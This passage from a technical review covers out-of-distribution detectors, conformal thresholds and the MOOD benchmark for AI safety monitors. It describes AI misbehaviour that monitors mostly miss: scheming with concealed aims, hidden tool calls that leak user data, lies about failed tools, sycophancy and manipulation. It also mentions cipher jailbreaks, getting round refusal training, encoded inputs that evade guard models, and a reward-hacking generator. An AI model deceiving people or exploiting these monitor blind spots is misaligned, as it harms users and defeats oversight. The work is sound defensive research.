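Generated names closed 46% of the gap to the true names on scenes, 29% on new species and models, 19% on similar classes and 1% on textures. These results relied on some knowledge of the outliers, because Cao and colleagues used different prompts for far, near and fine-grained ones. When they used the prompt for far outliers throughout, the method still beat known names alone in most cases.

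A better language model might not close much more of the gap. In one test with similar classes, the small LLaMA 2 7B did better than GPT-3.5 on FPR95. The method still needs a model that understands the known classes. Cao and colleagues suggest checking this first and using only the known class names if the model fails the check.

The test used images, and short class names are much easier to list than the ways a conversation can go wrong. The gap may well be wider for an unforeseen kind of deception.

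### An off-topic filter on real queries

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, tested generated outliers on a working application at JPMorgan Chase, a chatbot that answers questions about cash management. Its off-topic filter is close to an OOD detector, since harmless queries from the application serve as the reference data and the filter should flag anything outside the written definition of the topic.

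They took 250 harmless queries from production and generated 250 off-topic ones in a loop:

1. A language model writes queries that break the rule, using the definition and some real queries as a guide.
2. A second model sees one real query and one generated query, guesses which is which, and explains its guess.
3. A third model uses these explanations to revise the first model's prompt, so that the next queries look more realistic.
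4. The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when further changes no longer help.

The real queries were all harmless, and the generated ones all broke the rule. When Lakara and colleagues let the second model's prompt change as well, the model shifted from detecting generated text to detecting harm, so they kept that prompt fixed.

A classifier trained on the result could make the opposite mistake and learn to spot generated text instead of off-topic text. The test set would reveal this because it contains only real queries that people had annotated. A classifier that relied on the style of generated text would miss the off-topic ones.

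The small model Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned on this data, reached an accuracy of 76% and a macro F1 of 0.66. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the two labels. Accuracy is almost useless here because 154 of the 200 test queries were on topic, so a filter that never flags anything would score 77%. The two published figures imply that the trained filter caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 others.

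Recall was roughly 48% at a false positive rate of 16%, much worse than the near-perfect figures for mathematics problems. Some off-topic queries are presumably only just outside the topic. The loop still helped, since the same model trained on queries from a single pass had a macro F1 of 0.45. GPT-5.2 with instructions but no training also had 0.45.

### Declining to classify

A system can use an OOD score to withhold its verdict on some inputs, which is called selective classification. The classifier's *coverage* is the share of inputs it still decides, and its *risk* is its error rate on those. Withholding verdicts on unfamiliar inputs lowers the risk only if the classifier is wrong about them more often than about the rest.

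Abbas and colleagues tested this on a mixture of ID and near-OOD texts. They used a two-label Llama 2 7B for all the predictions and varied only the score used to decide which texts to remove. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

| Reference data and outliers | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | DICE | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, ToxiGen | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
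| Civil Comments, film reviews | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.176 | 0.092 |
| BeaverTails, sexual content, drugs and weapons | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.173 |
| BeaverTails, discrimination and hate speech | 0.143 | 0.189 | 0.178 | 0.155 |

At 80% coverage with ToxiGen as the OOD data, the detector trained on generated text removed 60% of the OOD texts, while DICE removed 34%. However, maximum softmax probability gave the lowest risk on both BeaverTails pairs. It did so even though, at 80% coverage on the first of these pairs, it removed only 27% of the OOD texts, compared with 44% for the trained detector.

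Abbas and colleagues say that maximum softmax probability mistakenly removed many ID texts on which the classifier had low confidence. For selective classification, however, removing those texts is hardly a mistake. Suppose a system can decline to judge 20 of 100 texts, and would get 8 of the 80 ID texts and 10 of the 20 OOD texts wrong. Declining all the OOD texts would leave 8 errors, while declining the 18 texts it would get wrong would leave none.

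| What it removes | Errors removed | Risk on the remaining 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 OOD texts and 10 ID texts, chosen without regard to confidence | 5 + 1 = 6 | 12/80 = 15% |
| 6 OOD texts and the 14 least confident ID texts | 3 + 7 = 10 | 8/80 = 10% |

The second method finds fewer unfamiliar texts but more errors. A developer who wants fewer misclassifications should probably use both scores, since a text can be familiar and still hard to label.

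The same idea applies to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people prefer. The reward model Starling-RM-7B-alpha picked the better answer in 98% of comparisons on ordinary chat but in only 58% on mathematics and code. Abbas and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained one extra layer to separate chat from reasoning tasks, so that developers could discard its scores on reasoning tasks. The layer was 94.8% accurate when trained on generated outliers and 95.2% when trained on real ones. However, chat and code are easy to tell apart, and the comparison includes no simpler detector.

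### Generated examples of harm

Guard models are often trained on a fairly narrow set of harmful prompts. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) widened one such set in *HarmAug*, where they trained a 435-million-parameter DeBERTa guard model to imitate the much larger Llama Guard 3. Their original data came from WildGuardMix, a labelled set of prompts and answers.

One study had a small language model write 100,000 harmful instructions, after working around its training to refuse such requests. For each instruction, one model wrote a refusal and another wrote a harmful answer. Llama Guard 3 then labelled the instruction alone, with the refusal, and with the harmful answer. Seeing both answers to the same instruction should help the classifier being trained learn that an answer can be harmless even when its subject is alarming. However, the labels include Llama Guard 3's mistakes, so a type of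 harm that it doesn't recognise will enter the training data as harmless.

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) generated examples aimed at a classifier's weak points. People wrote examples for each category of risk, and a language model expanded them, put them into realistic requests and varied the style. The researchers then computed a small, 300-million-parameter classifier's loss on existing training data. They dropped the 20% of examples with the highest loss, which were likely to be errors, and, of the rest, kept those with above-average loss. They fine-tuned a larger language model on these hard examples, had it write 10,000 more, and trained the small classifier on them.

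The table shows results without and then with the generated text. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. A test set is external if the training data included no text from the same dataset.

| Guard model | Test set | External? | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | OpenAI Moderation | Yes | 0.709 → 0.724 | 0.787 → 0.879 |
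| Lee and colleagues | ToxicChat | Yes | 0.612 → 0.628 | 0.684 → 0.755 |
| Lee and colleagues | HarmBench | Yes | 0.838 → 0.833 | 0.881 → 0.884 |
| Lee and colleagues | WildGuardMix | No | 0.751 → 0.758 | 0.834 → 0.827 |
| Ilin and colleagues | OpenAI Moderation | Yes | 0.595 → 0.615 | 0.704 → 0.751 |
| Ilin and colleagues | HarmBench | Yes | 0.839 → 0.874 | – |
| Ilin and colleagues | ToxicChat | No | 0.686 → 0.572 | 0.737 → 0.783 |
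| Ilin and colleagues | WildGuardMix | No | 0.818 → 0.848 | 0.913 → 0.914 |

(In Ilin and colleagues' version, HarmBench contains only harmful prompts. AUPRC is then 1 for any classifier, and the rise in F1 corresponds to a rise in recall from about 72% to 78%.)

None of these test sets came from the text generators, so the gains aren't due to testing a model on the kind of synthetic text it was trained on. In Lee and colleagues' results, AUPRC rose most on two external sets and fell slightly on the set related to the training data, as one would expect if training on the generated text helped the guard model with unfamiliar prompts.

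The guard model may also have improved partly because the new training data included 100,000 instructions without answers. Two of the test sets Lee and colleagues used, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, contain only prompts, while the other two contain prompts with answers.

Replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words in the existing prompts takes much less compute than generating text and achieved roughly half of the improvement, raising AUPRC to 0.839 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.714 on ToxicChat. Lee and colleagues tried six language models as generators. The best, which supplied the figures in the table, had an average AUPRC of 0.836 over the four sets. The other five had between 0.812 and 0.822, close to the 0.816 for word changes. The generators did look better by F1, since all six raised the average and word changes lowered it.

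Lee and colleagues found that average AUPRC kept rising as the number of generated instructions grew to 100,000, but with diminishing returns, perhaps because many instructions were redundant. The number of clusters of similar prompts rose from 65 to 332, which suggests more variety, although a larger dataset would probably form more clusters anyway.

On ToxicChat, the F1 of Ilin and colleagues' classifier fell from 0.686 to 0.572, but its AUPRC rose. The classifier therefore ranked prompts better but made worse decisions at its fixed threshold. A developer who adds generated training data has to set the threshold again.

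None of the tests in the table leaves a whole kind of harm out of the training data. The external test sets differ from that data in source and style but contain many of the same harms. The results are therefore evidence about new wording and new sources, but they give little evidence about a failure as unfamiliar as the lie about the to-do list.

### When the generator learns to mislabel

Ilin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the generator to produce harder examples. The reward was the classifier's loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the example's intended label. A higher loss was supposed to indicate a harder example.

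The generator learned an easier way to earn this reward, which was to write unsafe text when the prompt called for safe text, and the reverse. Suppose the classifier gives an ordinary request for a song a 2% probability of being harmful. If that request is labeled "harmful", it earns a reward of 3.9. A difficult but correctly labeled example, such as a harmful request to which the classifier gives a 30% probability, earns only 1.2. Training on the first example would teach the classifier to treat an ordinary request as harmful.

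Ordinary fine-tuning of the generator on hard examples gave the best results. Leaving out the examples with the highest loss may have helped, because high loss can come from a wrong label as well as a difficult case. A person, or at least a different model, needs to independently check the labels of automatically generated hard examples.

Lakara and colleagues avoided this problem because they designed their generator to produce realistic inputs instead of difficult ones. Besides the off-topic filter, they trained a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs meant to override an application's instructions. Half of the 500 attacks they generated were specific to their application, a search engine for financial reports, and half were general.

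On 581 real queries, 114 of them attacks, the filter had a macro F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.86 after a single pass of generation and 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with instructions alone. This is a good result on text the generator didn't write. But the people responsible for the application had defined what counted as an attack, so the test mostly measures how well the filter recognises anticipated attacks in real wording.

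### A new format defeats the generated data

Lee and colleagues also tested their guard model on encoded harmful conversations, a format that neither its original training data nor the generated instructions covered. Both their model and Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC below 0.5. The 100,000 generated instructions were ordinary sentences, so adding more of them would presumably not have helped.

They then fine-tuned both models further on 25 encoded conversations together with WildGuardMix. The small guard model's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on encoded conversations and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix, while Llama Guard 3 still performed poorly. Twenty-five conversations are too few to show how well the guard model would handle other encodings, but the result does show that a small guard model can learn a new format quickly once someone has noticed it and supplied examples. An OOD detector could help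 people notice new formats, since encoded text is easy to distinguish from ordinary conversation, even for a guard model that cannot decode it.

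## Setting the threshold and combining the detector with a safety classifier

The threshold on the OOD score determines which inputs the classifier handles alone. Suppose the scores follow N(0,1) for in-distribution inputs and N(2,1) for unfamiliar inputs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

| Threshold | ID inputs flagged | Unfamiliar inputs that the classifier decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86% |
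| 2.33 | 1% | 63% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 24% |

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms. The developer can measure the false alarm rate on ID data before launch, but recall depends on which unfamiliar inputs turn up. Developers therefore usually fix the false alarm rate and accept the resulting recall.

### Choosing the threshold from calibration data

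Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe split conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out data without assuming anything about the shape of the scores' distribution. Applied to an OOD score, it has four steps:

1. Fit the classifier and the detector, then stop changing them.
2. Score n new ID inputs that played no part in the fitting. These are the calibration data.
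3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the target false alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag any later input that scores above the threshold.

With 2,160 safe calibration conversations and a 1% target, the threshold's rank is 2,161 × 0.99 = 2,139.39, which rounds up to 2,140. The threshold is therefore the 2,140th smallest score, and 20 of the calibration conversations score above it.

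If a new conversation comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 2,161 places when ranked with theirs. It exceeds the threshold in 21 of those places, so the probability of a false alarm is 21/2,161 = 0.97%. Using the 2,139th score as the threshold would raise this to 22/2,161 = 1.02%, just above the 1% limit. With fewer than 99 calibration inputs, k would be larger than n, so no observed score could guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

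The 0.97% false alarm rate is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains how much the rate varies from one set to another. In this example, the actual false alarm rate follows a Beta(21, 2140) distribution if no scores are tied. It lies between about 0.65% and 1.34% for 90% of calibration sets, and exceeds 1% for about 42% of them.

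A developer who has only one calibration set may want more assurance than that. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) use stricter thresholds that keep the false alarm rate below the target with a chosen probability. For a probability of 90%, the threshold in the example would be the 2,145th smallest score, and the average rate would fall to 0.74%.

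The same rule works for a safety classifier's own score. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three language models that rated emails as phishing or spam, and recommends at least 1,000 calibration examples. The threshold is hard to set precisely when a model gives few distinct scores. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different probabilities, and a threshold tuned on validation data in the ordinary way flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails instead of the intended 1%. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

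GPT-4o gave ten different values, and the conformal threshold reduced its recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three randomised runs produced 105 different values and raised recall to 73.2%, with 0.5% of legitimate emails flagged. A developer who asks a language model to rate how unfamiliar a conversation is should expect the same difficulty.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms on inputs from the same distribution as the calibration data. It holds for any score, even a random number, which would flag about 1% of harmful inputs.

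A conformal threshold gives no guarantee for OOD inputs. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which uses one in a safety filter for robots, states this restriction. A system that flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations can therefore flag nearly all harmless Swahili ones and still miss most lies about tools, as in the results from Feng and colleagues.

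Ordinary traffic can also change. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a small classifier on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on legitimate emails from another, it flagged 2.1% instead of 1%. If the total variation distance between old and new traffic is ε, the false alarm rate is at most α + ε. This bound is useful only when ε is small. In their data, a simple text classifier could identify which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so ε was probably close to 1.

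Developers can instead adjust the threshold as traffic changes. One method that *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses for comparison does this after every prediction, but it needs the correct label each time. A monitoring team that reviews only flagged conversations doesn't have all of those labels. In the same paper, the accuracy of a small model trained to sort ordinary prompts into 14 safety categories fell from 78.5% on such prompts to 59.1% on adversarial rewrites.

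Errors in the calibration data matter too. The standard theory assumes that these data contain no outliers, and *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines what happens when they do. Suppose 20 of the 2,160 conversations are unnoticed failures with the highest scores. The 2,140th smallest score is then the highest score of any genuine ID conversation. The false alarm rate falls to about 1/2,141, or 0.05%, but the detector misses many failures it would otherwise have caught.

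### What a flag should trigger

Feng and colleagues suggest blocking a flagged response or reporting the conversation to the developer for review. The system could also abstain and fall back on a safer option, such as using a slower monitor or asking the user to confirm. In the to-do-list example, the assistant's interface could show the user the function's error message.

The right action depends on which component raised the alarm. A high score from the guard model is evidence of harm and can justify blocking. A high OOD score only means that the guard model's score is less reliable, so blocking on that basis alone would stop many people from using the service in a language that is new to the guard model. Reviewing flagged cases afterwards interrupts nobody, but it is too late to protect a user who has already acted on a lie.

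Bista and colleagues grade their actions using the conformal p-value,

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above S(x)) / (n + 1).

The rule in the worked example is to flag inputs with p ≤ 0.01. The email-screening system clears an email automatically if p is above 0.10, sends it to an analyst if p is between 0.01 and 0.10 or to a specialist if p is between 0.005 and 0.01, and blocks it reversibly if p is 0.005 or below. On average, it blocks at most 0.5% of legitimate emails, but up to 10% need some intervention. For a service with a million conversations a day, that could mean 100,000 interventions a day, so a developer should choose thresholds based on how many reviews staff can handle.

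### Adding the two scores together

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for abstaining when a classifier faces both difficult ID inputs and OOD inputs. Let a be the cost of a wrong verdict on an ID input, b the cost of letting an OOD input through, and c the cost of withholding the verdict on an ID input, with b also reflecting how common OOD inputs are. Accepting an input x then costs

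a · p(x | ID) · (1 − max P(y | x)) + b · p(x | OOD),

while rejecting it costs c · p(x | ID). Dividing both by p(x | ID) shows that the system should abstain when

a · (1 − max P(y | x)) + b · p(x | OOD)/p(x | ID) > c.

The first term measures the classifier's uncertainty, and the second is the density ratio that an OOD score is meant to approximate. The table uses a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and c = 0.1.

| Input | Classifier's top probability | Density ratio | Left-hand side | Decision |
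|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.018 | Accept |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.33 | Abstain |
| Unfamiliar, with a confident verdict | 0.99 | 2 | 0.208 | Abstain |

A system using only the classifier's confidence would accept the third input, and one using only the density ratio would accept the second.

A harm monitor needs a different first term, because a confident "unsafe" verdict should raise an alarm instead of lowering the score. Feng and colleagues use

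S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x),

where S_guard is the guard model's raw output. They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate. This requires no OOD data, so the unfamiliar failures remain a fair test. It also limits how much the detector can contribute, and a developer willing to miss a few more familiar harms could choose a larger λ.

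In the weighted sum, a confident "safe" verdict can cancel a high OOD score, even though a guard model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input. With λ = 0.1 and a threshold of 4, if a lie about a tool gets a guard score of −6 and a Mahalanobis distance of 95, the sum is −6 + 9.5 = 3.5 and the lie passes. A familiar borderline conversation with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 60 gets −1 + 6 = 5 and raises an alarm.

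In Narasimhan and colleagues' rule, neither term can be negative, so a large density ratio is enough by itself to flag an input. A detector with its own threshold could also flag an input by itself, but the permitted false alarm rate would then have to be split between the detector and the classifier. When Feng and colleagues halved the permitted rate from 1% to 0.5%, the guard model's average recall fell from 38.8% to 33.7%. A detector given the other 0.5% would have to recover those five points before the combination did better than the guard model alone. Feng and colleagues did not test separate thresholds.

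### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues published the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark in May 2026. To build its guard-model training set, they took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations for training assistants, and had a language model answer each one with a specified degree of harmful intent. Another model scored how harmful each answer was, and they used these scores to label the conversations safe or unsafe.

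Seven test sets contain failures that they kept out of this training set.

| Test set | Conversations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | The user disguises a harmful request, for example with a cipher, and the assistant answers it |
| Missing tools | 1,458 | The assistant says that a failed function call succeeded, or pretends to have a function that doesn't exist |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | The assistant secretly does something nobody asked for, such as emailing the user's data to a third party |
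| Insecure code | 1,998 | The assistant writes code with a security flaw |
| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant's written reasoning sets out a harmful aim and a plan to conceal it |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully |
| Controlling | 1,499 | The assistant nudges the user towards harmful or compromising actions |

The first four sets have unusual prompts. The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual answers.

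The language model that checked the training data for these failures also checked the test sets, and found the intended failure in 92.8% to 100% of each set's conversations. In the guard model's training data, it flagged 0.3% to 2.9% of conversations for six of the failures and 7.8% for controlling answers. Most of these matches may be false positives, but the guard model also had its highest recall on controlling answers, so that set may be the least unfamiliar of the seven. Feng and colleagues also checked that the test conversations couldn't be identified by their length or reading level.

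They tested four kinds of detector:

- An ensemble of five guard models, which uses the highest of their five scores.
- The perplexity of a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations.
- The Mahalanobis distance of a guard model's activations from those of safe training conversations.
- A model trained only to follow general instructions, which rates how well a conversation follows a set of written principles and how uncertain it is about that rating.

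### What the detectors caught

The table gives recall in percent for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 language model, with the threshold set to flag 1% of safe ID conversations.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
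| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average without familiar harms | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published averages include the familiar harms, so they overstate recall on unfamiliar failures by about seven points. They also slightly understate the benefit of the detectors. Using both detectors adds 7.9 points on the seven unfamiliar sets.

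Most of that benefit comes from jailbreaks and scheming. On missing tools, Mahalanobis distance raised the number of conversations caught from about 9 to about 39 out of 1,458. Using both detectors gave the best average but did worse on tools and code than Mahalanobis distance alone.

Feng and colleagues set the threshold on the same 2,160 safe conversations they used to measure the 1% false positive rate, so the rate on new conversations would vary, as in the conformal example. The benefit also depends on the threshold. At a 0.5% false positive rate, the published average was 33.7% for the guard model alone and between 34.9% and 36.0% with detectors added. At 2%, the combination with Mahalanobis distance reached 56.3%. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms would gain little from these detectors.

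### Why the detectors help with some failures and not others

Averaging over the whole conversation explains why perplexity helps more with flattery than with lies about tools, but not why adding perplexity lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. That drop probably occurred because function calls follow a rigid format, so most of their tokens are easy to predict. Conversations with these calls have unusually low perplexity, which lowers their rank in the weighted sum.

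To understand Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in the activations of a guard model built on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay near this line, while tool deceptions and insecure code lay far from it. The sets farthest from the line had the largest relative gains in recall.

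Relative gains are misleading here because recall on these sets started at or near zero. In percentage points, recall rose by 3.2 on insecure code, 3.0 on missing tools and 0.4 on hidden tool calls, compared with 22.2 on jailbreaks. A set can look separate in a plot of two directions but not stand out when the distance combines thousands of them. The confident "safe" verdicts may also have outweighed the distance.

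The choice of activations had a large effect. The published average was 44.8% with the guard model's activations at the last token of the conversation, while the best result with the original pretrained model's activations was 40.0%. Feng and colleagues explain that training leads the guard model to gather information about safety at the last token, where it makes its decision.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' objection to using a supervised classifier's features. But fine-tuning may have reduced irrelevant variation in topic and style, which was their other concern about distance scores. Their main objection is still consistent with the results on tools and code, since training had never required the guard model to represent honesty about an error message.

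The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model, with a published average of 37.1%. An ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs only if its members disagree about them. These five gave highly correlated scores, probably because they shared a base model and a training set.

The instruction-tuned model did much worse. Its ratings alone caught a published average of 18.2% with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and nothing with the other five base models. It occasionally gave safe conversations very poor ratings, so the threshold had to be extreme. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible rating, no threshold can catch anything without exceeding the 1% limit. Still, its ratings with Gemma 2 9B caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any other method in the comparison. Adding its uncertainty score to the guard model raised the published average to 41.2%.

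### A small monitor with detectors against a larger guard model

Feng and colleagues report that adding detectors to a small guard model helped more than making the guard model 20 times larger. With both detectors, a guard model built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a published average of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. Computing perplexity requires a second fine-tuned model, so the small system needs more compute than a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it still needs far less than the 32-billion-parameter one.

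The small system caught more scheming than the other system (43.3% against 24.8%), but fewer controlling answers (74.2% against 86.3%) and fewer familiar harms (84.2% against 88.6%).

The comparison also doesn't hold for Gemma 2, where the 2-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors averaged 34.8%, below the 38.8% of the 9-billion-parameter guard model alone. Nor did the benefit of detectors grow steadily with size. The average with both detectors fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion, barely above the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. On this evidence, a developer can expect detectors to help at most sizes but can't count on them to replace a larger guard model.

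### Whether more varied training data would be enough

Commercial guard models are trained on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, and that variety alone might help them detect new kinds. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the seven failure sets to the training data and measured recall on the rest.

For each set left out, they compared six guard models, each trained with one of the other sets added, with a single guard model trained with all six added. They counted a conversation as caught by the six models if any of them flagged it. Both approaches benefit when two failures are similar, so a better result from the single model should reflect the variety of its training data. The table gives recall in percent for Gemma 2 9B and repeats the earlier results for the guard model with both detectors.

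| Failure left out | Six guard models, one set each | One guard model, all six sets | Original guard model with both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6 | 61.2 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 28.4 | 30.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 23.5 | 40.7 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 58.4 | 81.6 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8 | 58.2 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 90.7 | 88.5 | 89.7 |

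Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls but made little difference elsewhere. The pattern changed with the base model. With the largest Qwen2.5, the six models together caught 27.8% of missing-tool deceptions, while the single model caught 7.3%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

The test is somewhat unfair to the single model, which is allowed to flag only 1% of safe conversations. Each of the six models is allowed to flag 1%, so together they could flag up to 6%. Where the two approaches have similar recall, variety may have helped more than the table suggests.

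In the last two columns, the single guard model with varied training data also did better than the original guard model with both OOD detectors, catching an average of 51.8% over the seven failures compared with 39.2%. Much of this difference comes from the two kinds of tool deception, which resemble each other. Without them, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%, and the remaining advantage comes from scheming. MOOD also has no honest conversations about failed tools, so a guard model that had learned to label every function call unsafe would score well. Varied data and detectors can be combined, so the obvious next experiment is to add the detectors to the guard model with varied training.

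### False alarms in Swahili

MOOD's only harmless OOD set contains 500 safe conversations in Swahili. The table shows how many each system flagged.

| System (Gemma 2 9B) | Swahili conversations flagged, % |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0 |
| With the instruction-tuned model's uncertainty | 1.1 |
| With perplexity | 10.9 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4 |
| With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 97.8 |
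| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili conversations | 7.6 |

The repair in the last row left the published average recall at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove harmless false alarms of this kind.

So few examples can have such an effect because refitting the detector on them increases its estimate of the variance in the direction they share. Suppose Swahili moves a conversation's activations in one particular direction, and this adds D to its squared Mahalanobis distance. If a fraction f of the refitting data is in Swahili, that contribution falls to about D/(1 + fD).

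Suppose an ordinary conversation has a distance of 60 and D = 6,400. A Swahili conversation then has a squared distance of 3,600 + 6,400 = 10,000, so its distance is 100. These distances are invented, but Feng and colleagues report typical values between 50 and 100. With 20 Swahili conversations among 40,000, f is 0.0005, and D falls to 6,400/4.2 ≈ 1,520. This reduces the Swahili conversation's distance from 100 to about 72, which could easily be below the threshold.

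The same calculation suggests that the repair won't help with most other kinds of harmless new input, because it widens the distribution only in the direction that Swahili conversations share. If another language moves activations by the same amount in an unrelated direction, its distance stays at 100. If the two directions partly overlap, with a cosine of 0.5 after scaling by the reference data's variance, the distance falls only to about 94. Related languages might therefore benefit, but a new file format or an unusual dialect probably wouldn't.

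Feng and colleagues tested the repair only on Swahili. A useful experiment would add 20 Swahili conversations and then measure false alarms in several other languages and formats. If the repair doesn't reduce those false alarms too, the developer would have to repeat it for each kind of novelty, after someone has noticed the false alarms and checked that the conversations are harmless. Even after the repair, Swahili speakers would face 7.6 times the intended false alarm rate.

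### The cost for a million conversations

A service might have a million conversations, of which 100 are failures, 10,000 are harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language, and the other 989,900 are ordinary and safe. If the failures are evenly divided among MOOD's seven kinds, and Gemma 2 9B performs on the unfamiliar language as it does on Swahili, it would give the following results.

| System | Failures caught | False alarms, ordinary conversations | False alarms, unfamiliar language | Flags per failure caught |
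|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 31 | 9,899 | 0 | 317 |
| With perplexity | 36 | 9,899 | 1,090 | 304 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 38 | 9,899 | 9,840 | 519 |
| The same, after adding 20 conversations | 38 | 9,899 | 760 | 281 |

Mahalanobis distance finds about seven more failures but raises 9,840 more false alarms, or roughly 1,400 for each additional failure. After the repair, the number of false alarms per additional failure falls to about 110. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing all the flags takes about 330 hours for the guard model, 660 for the unrepaired system and 360 for the repaired system.

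All four systems flag thousands of harmless conversations, which far outnumber the failures they catch, mainly because failures are so rare. Even a system that caught all 100 failures would have a false alarm rate of 1% on ordinary conversations, so it would raise at least 99 false alarms for every failure.

A second, slower monitor could reduce the number of conversations that people have to read. If it dismissed 95% of false alarms and kept 90% of the failures, reviewers of the repaired system would see about 570 conversations, 34 of them failures. Those percentages are assumptions, and the second monitor might well miss the same kinds of failure as the first.

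A developer might prefer to control the share of flags that are false alarms. Bates and colleagues show that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can do this with conformal p-values. Given m conversations and a permitted share q, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the k conversations with the smallest p-values.

With 2,160 calibration conversations, no p-value can be below 1/2,161 = 0.00046. For a million conversations and q = 10%, at least 4,628 would need this minimum value before the procedure flagged any. If 100 of the million were failures and the rest were ordinary traffic, only about 460 ordinary conversations would have it, plus at most the 100 failures, so the procedure would almost certainly flag nothing. Catching most of the failures with only 10% false flags would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, which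 would take about 100,000 calibration conversations and a far better detector. The procedure also counts flagging a harmless Swahili conversation as a correct detection, because it controls errors about unfamiliarity, not harm.

### Replications and other approaches

No independent replication of MOOD seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so the results rest on one preprint and two families of base models. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* makes an older criticism that applies to the whole approach. It argues that developers should judge a monitor by how well it discards a model's wrong predictions, and that detecting OOD inputs is a poor substitute. MOOD partly meets this objection because it measures recall on harmful conversations instead of crediting a detector for flagging any unfamiliar input.

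*CorrectGuard* (2026) takes the more direct route of training a second model to predict whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. The researchers tested it on 13 datasets, holding each one out of training in turn. The best versions put labelled examples in a language model's prompt. On average, they were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than assuming the guardrail is always right. Two of the three methods improved accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets.

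These figures can't be compared with MOOD's because they measure overall accuracy, not recall at a low false positive rate. A held-out dataset may also contain familiar harms in new wording. Running this kind of error predictor on MOOD's seven failure sets, at the same 1% false positive rate, would show whether it can detect a lie about a failed function call without any labelled examples of one.

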